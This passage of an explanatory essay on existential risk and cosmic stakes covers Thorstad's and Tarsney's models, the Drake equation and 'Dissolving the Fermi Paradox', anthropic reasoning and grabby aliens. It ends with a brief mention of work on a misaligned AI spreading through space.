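The gain from waiting doubles about every 12 billion years, so waiting another 12 billion years is worthwhile only if the civilisation has a better than even chance of surviving that long. Over the full 1.4 × 10^12 years, or 1.4 × 10^10 centuries, a constant extinction risk of r per century leaves a survival chance of exp(−1.4 × 10^10 × r). When r is about 5 × 10^-9, this chance is 10^-30, which cancels the whole gain, so the full wait is worthwhile only if the risk is below one in 200 million per century. Waiting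 only until the universe cools to 10^-8 K would take about 270 billion years, but the gain would also be smaller, so the limit rises only to about 7 × 10^-9. Ord's estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years, one in six, is more than thirty million times the limit for the full wait.

Such a low risk is less far-fetched for a civilisation with backups. In a 2012 technical report, *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong showed that a system could have some chance of lasting forever if it kept adding copies, even very slowly. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of failing in any century, failures are independent, and the survivors replace any lost copies. With nine copies, the chance of losing them all in a given century is one in a billion. If the civilisation adds two more copies each time its age grows tenfold, the risk per century falls with the square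 of its age, and the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total.

Copies of a civilisation may not fail independently. They can share a design flaw or destroy one another in a war, so having several protects better against asteroids than against bad decisions. Still, Sandberg told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with a podcast, that civilisations probably collapse through bad luck, since their risk of collapse doesn't seem to grow with age. He said that having several copies is probably the best protection.

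### Does a larger future raise the stakes in proportion?

The chance of survival matters just as much without any sleeping aliens, as the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r in expectation. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

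f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk cancels out. Even abolishing this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, because the later risks remain. If the value of a century grows steadily, as v, 2v, 3v and so on, the project is worth f × v/r, which is five times as much at a risk of 20%. That is still not astronomical, and it shrinks as the risk rises. In Thorstad's models, greater danger is therefore a reason to value prevention less, although people who think humanity is in great danger often conclude the opposite.

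Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, asks whether effects on the distant future are too hard to predict to outweigh nearer benefits, as longtermists believe they do. In one of his two models, humanity settles the stars, and the value at stake grows with the cube of time because the settled region is a growing sphere. The model also assumes a constant rate r of events that would wipe out whatever difference we had made, such as a later extinction. The expected total is then proportional to 1/r^4, so halving r multiplies it by sixteen, while doubling the speed of settlement multiplies it by eight. The chance of survival falls exponentially, which eventually outweighs cubic growth. The gain from a cooling universe also grows exponentially, which is why that case has a sharp threshold.

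Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. On some plausible views of the world, however, it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, which he calls "Pascalian" after Pascal's wager. He deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives this and simplicity as reasons for the constant rate. Since r describes the long run, his model still allows for a dangerous period now.

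Much depends on whether that danger will pass. If the risk is high today but soon falls to a very low level and stays there, surviving the dangerous period secures a very long future, and the value of prevention becomes astronomical again. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and considers it the best reply to his argument, but he doesn't think the evidence supports it. In an earlier essay, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he concluded that the arguments for it that don't appeal to AI are too weak. One reason to expect the risk to fall is that settlements on other worlds could serve as backups, but they would have to be established before a catastrophe.

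The dispute has continued. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that common estimates of the stakes use risk over the whole future instead of risk per period, ignore the other dangers that would remain, and neglect how populations grow and shrink. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that correcting these mistakes does not greatly weaken the case for prevention.

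Uncertainty about the risk helps the defenders. Suppose the risk is one in six this century, and there is a 1% chance that it then drops permanently to one in 100 million per century. A project that cuts this century's risk by a hundredth is worth 0.01v if the risk never changes. Allowing for the 1% chance raises its value to over 1,600v. For his model to settle the question, Thorstad would have to be extremely confident that the danger won't pass. But almost all of the project's value comes from the 1% chance, and that estimate also needs to be justified.

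The aestivation multiplier is so large that it invites arguments from Pascalian probabilities, which are far smaller than one per cent. Even if it has only one chance in 10^18 of being both real and within humanity's reach, it makes the expected future about a trillion times larger. Bennett's thermodynamics and Thorstad's risk estimates will do little to change the mind of someone who accepts that multiplication.

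## Does the silent sky need explaining, and does it warn of extinction?

Two quantities in the estimate of what extinction would cost are still open: A, the chance that nobody else would use the galaxies, and S, the chance that humanity lasts long enough to use them. The silence of the sky bears on both. People call it a paradox because of a multiplication known as the Drake equation, after the astronomer Frank Drake. It estimates the number N of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

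N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction f_i of the planets with life, and a fraction f_c of intelligent species become detectable. They stay detectable for L years on average.

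Most people who use the equation put in a point estimate, a single best guess, for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this habit creates the paradox, and they illustrate it with a toy example. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is e^-100, or 3.7 × 10^-44, which would make an empty galaxy almost impossible to explain.

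If each factor instead varies at random across its whole range, the average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy, but most of those civilisations are in crowded galaxies. In half the cases the expected number is below about nine, and 21% of galaxies have no civilisation. The best guesses were reasonable, but treating them as certain made an empty galaxy seem about 10^42 times less likely than it was.

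### Real ranges for the real equation

Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues split these estimates into their component factors and recombined them at random, so that one author's figure for the origin of life might be combined with another's for the lifetime of civilisations. The average N was 53 million, but in 30% of the combinations N was below one. They treat that 30% as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

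They then estimated the ranges themselves. The most uncertain factor is f_l, which depends on how often chemistry produces life in a given volume of suitable material, how much of this material a planet has, and for how long. The volume alone is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, because the suitable material might be anything from a whole ocean to a thin film near a hot vent. The rate at which chemistry produces life is even more uncertain. As a simplified example (not theirs), suppose life needs one particular chain of molecules to form by chance, with four possible molecules at each position. A chain of 50 has about one chance in 10^30 per attempt, and a chain of 150 has one in 10^90. Nobody knows how long the shortest workable chain is, or how many chains would work.

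Sandberg and colleagues modelled the number of times life should begin on a habitable planet with a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This median favours life, since it makes life common in half of all cases. The other factors have much narrower ranges, such as 0.001 to 1 for the fraction of life-bearing planets that develop intelligent life (f_i) and 100 to 10 billion years for how long civilisations remain detectable (L). On these assumptions, the mean number of civilisations per galaxy is 27 million, yet there is a 52% chance that we are alone in ours and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

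Adding galaxies changes these percentages little. Going from one galaxy to the whole observable universe multiplies the number of places where a civilisation could arise by about ten billion, but the chance of finding nobody else falls only from 52% to 38%. The 2013 paper on intergalactic travel added at most 388 million galaxies from which probes could have reached us. With point estimates, each extra galaxy makes the silence more puzzling, but a few hundred million more make no practical difference if life is so rare that a galaxy has one chance in 10^30 of producing it.

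### What we learn from seeing nobody

All these figures are credences before taking the silence into account. Sandberg and colleagues updated them using four different descriptions of what astronomers have failed to find:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 surveyed stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
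| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

A survey of 1,000 stars would probably find no civilisations even if our galaxy had a million of them, because it has some 300 billion stars. The survey of other galaxies covers far more space, but the authors allow a 50% chance that no civilisation can re-engineer a whole galaxy. Its failure to find anything therefore can't change the odds by more than a factor of two.

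Settlement gives much stronger evidence because it covers the galaxy's whole history. Suppose that N is one and civilisations last a million years. A new one then appears every million years, which makes 10,000 over ten billion years. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around ten million years, so any of those 10,000 could have filled it long ago. Even if 99% stayed at home, the chance that none of the other hundred spread would be e^-100. (The formula printed in the preprint has a term that would keep the chance of silence above two thirds however common civilisations were. That is incompatible with the 99.6% and is presumably a misprint.)

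This reasoning is weakest where it assumes we would notice settlers if they were here. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that surveys count against conspicuous civilisations but can't exclude machines that expand quietly. If there is a one-in-ten chance that settlers would be invisible to us for a reason they all share, the 99.6% drops to about 90% and the 85% to about 76%. The silence still favours an empty galaxy, but less strongly than the table suggests.

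### Is the silence a warning?

Bostrom and Hanson feared that the Great Filter might lie ahead of us. Sandberg and colleagues found that the silent sky is only very weak evidence that it does.

Seeing nobody rules out the cases where N is large, which lowers the estimates of all the factors, the most uncertain ones furthest. As a rough guide, if every factor had a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, each factor's share of the fall in N would be proportional to the square of its standard deviation. The standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude for the origin of life and about 2.3 for the lifetime of civilisations, so a ten-billionfold fall in N would shorten the estimated lifetime by only about 5%. In the paper's full calculation, the absence of settlers lowers the median for f_l by a factor of about 10^37 and leaves the median lifetime at around a million years.

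This result fails if the uncertainty about the past factors shrinks below about seven orders of magnitude, because the estimate of the lifetime could then fall as far as theirs. It can also fail if f_c is radically uncertain. The authors let f_c vary only between 0.01 and 1, a range they took from the literature and admit has no clear argument behind it. If almost every technological species destroyed itself before anyone could notice it, and escaping that fate were as unlikely as the origin of life may be, the silence would warn of extinction.

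A sequence of chemical accidents can easily have a probability of 10^-50, but ordinary catastrophes would leave a far larger fraction of civilisations alive. A danger could still kill us without being reliable enough to explain the silence. The silence is therefore weak evidence about S in either direction, and estimating S requires studying nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks directly.

### How uncertain is the origin of life?

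The strongest published criticism concerns the huge range for f_l. In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* (2020), James Fodor rebuilt the model and replaced this range with one drawn from the literature, as the paper does for f_i. The chance of an empty observable universe fell from 26% in his reconstruction to 0.004%, while the chance of an empty galaxy hardly changed, at about 50%. With ranges he found more plausible, including f_l between 0.01 and 1, the chance was 6% for an empty galaxy and practically zero for an empty observable universe. He also checked six of the lowest published estimates of f_l and f_i that the paper used and found that it misreported four of them, which weakens the resampling result.

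Sandberg and colleagues had already tried the opposite test. They set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature and left only f_l uncertain. This still gave a 41% chance of an empty galaxy and a 32% chance of an empty observable universe. Together, the two tests show that a wide range for f_l is enough to make an empty observable universe plausible in the model, and that without it the model gives almost no chance of one. Neither test shows whether 50 orders of magnitude is the right width.

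Fodor objects that the paper bases its range partly on how long proteins would take to fold by random search, when early life probably relied on unknown catalysts that sped up the process. The objection is fair, but the conclusion doesn't depend on such a wide range. With a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude and the same optimistic values for the other parameters, there is still about a 13% chance of an empty galaxy and a 1% chance of an empty observable universe.

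His own range is harder to defend. He takes it largely from Lineweaver and Davis (2002), who argued that because life started early on Earth, it probably starts easily. They first treated every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption that *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) also criticises. Before any evidence is considered, this assumption gives only a one in a thousand chance that life starts on fewer than one planet in a thousand. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, concluded that the early start is some evidence that life is common, but doesn't rule out that life has begun only once in the history of the universe.

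The evidence has become stronger since then. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, compares a fast origin of life with a slow one, given that we could only have evolved on a planet where life started in time. The odds favor a fast origin by 3 to 1 based on microfossils from 3.7 billion years ago, 9 to 1 based on carbon isotopes from 4.1 billion years ago, and 13 to 1 based on a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. The odds can't become enormous, however rare life is, because on the few planets where a slow process succeeds, it will sometimes succeed early.

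With those odds in the paper's model, the chance that we are alone falls from 52% to about 15% for the galaxy, and from 38% to about 5% for the observable universe. But the absence of settlers would then raise both figures almost to their original levels. In any galaxy where life starts easily, the paper's ranges for the other factors imply at least several hundred civilisations over ten billion years, and none seems to have come here.

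If Kipping is right, some other factor is probably very small. Kipping notes that Earth-like conditions may be rare. Intelligence may also be much less likely than the paper's range of 0.001 to 1 allows. In a popular account, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg says that he and his coauthors chose that range for simplicity, and that there are good reasons to think f_i is uncertain by a hundred orders of magnitude too. Knowing that life starts easily would make the silence a warning only if we also had good reason to think that intelligence usually follows.

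Researchers disagree about how likely intelligent life is to evolve. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Bonsall (2021) modelled the timing of major evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, and concluded that they would typically take longer than the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Intelligent life would then probably be very rare. Mills and colleagues (2025) argue that there may have been no such hard steps. Complex life may have appeared late because it had to wait for environmental changes, such as a build-up of oxygen, after which it might have evolved fairly readily.

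The early start that Kipping counts as evidence for an easy origin of life could instead mean, under the hard-steps model, that life's origin was one of many difficult steps. If Earth had about 5.4 billion years to complete n hard steps, the average gap between them would be 5.4/(n + 1) billion years, however difficult each step was. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate that life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, the gap expected with 12 or 13 hard steps. By the same formula, the roughly 1.1 billion years Earth has left for complex life suggest only about four hard steps.

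### Is our own existence evidence?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord don't count our existence as evidence that life is common. Some philosophers think they should. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour a possible world in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains.

Grace (2010) used this assumption in *SIA doomsday* to argue that the filter is probably ahead of us. Grace compared two possible universes that seem equally likely. In the first, very few planets reach our stage, and all of them go on to spread. In the second, a billion times as many reach our stage, but only one in a billion of those spreads. Both universes look equally silent, but the second contains a billion times as many civilisations like ours. The self-indication assumption therefore favours the second by a billion to one, and in that universe we are almost certainly doomed. According to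 an abstract quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), Grace later examined three anthropic principles and found that two of them reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction.

The assumption also undermines the main result of "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox". It multiplies the credence in each value of f_l by f_l, which leaves almost no credence in the very low values that made an empty universe plausible.

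Not everyone agrees that we should reason this way. The self-indication assumption would let a philosopher prefer one theory to another by a trillion to one, without making any measurements, because it implies a trillion times as many observers. Under a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random observer among those who actually exist. If the universe is large enough to contain someone like us whether life is common or rare, our existence then gives us no reason to think that life is common. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that even people who accept self-indication may escape Grace's conclusion, because the assumption may even more strongly favour the idea that we live in a simulation.

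Lukas Finnveden (2019) started from the paper's distributions and asked what self-indication implies for our decisions. He excluded cases where a future filter is almost certain to stop us, because our choices could then hardly affect the galaxies. In the remaining cases, he found that civilisations are about as common as they could be without our having met one. He estimated that other civilisations would already have settled 95% of the reachable universe by the time humanity got there, and that they would eventually take 64% of the remaining 5% if humanity never came.

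### If others would settle the same galaxies

Hanson and colleagues also expect other civilisations to exist, but they start from the puzzle of why humanity arrived so early. If intelligent life requires several hard steps, it should mostly appear on planets that stay habitable far longer than Earth, around small stars that burn for trillions of years. In most versions of their model, more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today. They explain our early arrival by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen early.

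They estimate that these "loud" civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. We don't see them because they expand so close to the speed of light that their light arrives only shortly before they do. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's share were similar, it would be at most about a 140th of the four billion galaxies that the 2013 paper's fastest probes could reach. If humanity died out, its neighbours would presumably take that share too.

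The explanation works only if there are several hard steps and planets of small stars are suitable for advanced life. It also requires civilisations to be common enough to fill the universe, but not so common that they have already filled it. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) shows how narrow that range is, using a simpler model without hard steps. Self-spreading machines travelling at a tenth of light speed would by now have filled half the universe if about one galaxy in a million had launched them. At close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough. The filled fraction is 1 − e^(−X), where X is proportional to the launch rate, so raising the rate a hundredfold can take the universe from 10% full to almost entirely full.

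The paper's original distribution for the origin of life gives a hundredfold range less than 2% of the probability. Without self-indication or Hanson's argument from earliness, we should therefore expect the reachable universe to be empty and A to be close to one. Self-indication strongly favours that range, because universes within it contain the most civilisations that still see an empty sky.

*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) estimates that if humanity never spread, other civilizations would take about 84% of the resources it would have had. The figure comes from simulations in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Finnveden's more conservative model gives 64%. Both numbers assume a form of evidential decision theory, in which you count what your choice implies about exact copies of you elsewhere, who will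 choose as you do. Crowded universes contain more copies, so they get more weight. If you count only the effects you cause, the universes where humanity is alone matter most, because humanity has the most to gain there. The essay finds that, in this case, other civilizations would replace little of the loss.

Even 84% would reduce the loss from extinction only about sixfold, which is small compared with the factor of 10^23 between Bostrom's estimates for biological and digital lives. The reduction is that large only if the newcomers' lives are worth as much as ours. If they are worth half as much, the loss is still 58% of the original amount, and if they are worth nothing, the loss isn't reduced at all.

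The discount also depends on how humanity dies out. After a pandemic or a nuclear war, other civilisations could still settle the galaxies. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, from the same series of essays, gives more weight to preventing an AI with bad goals from spreading through space, because an AI that wiped out humanity and then expanded would take the galaxies from other civilisations too.
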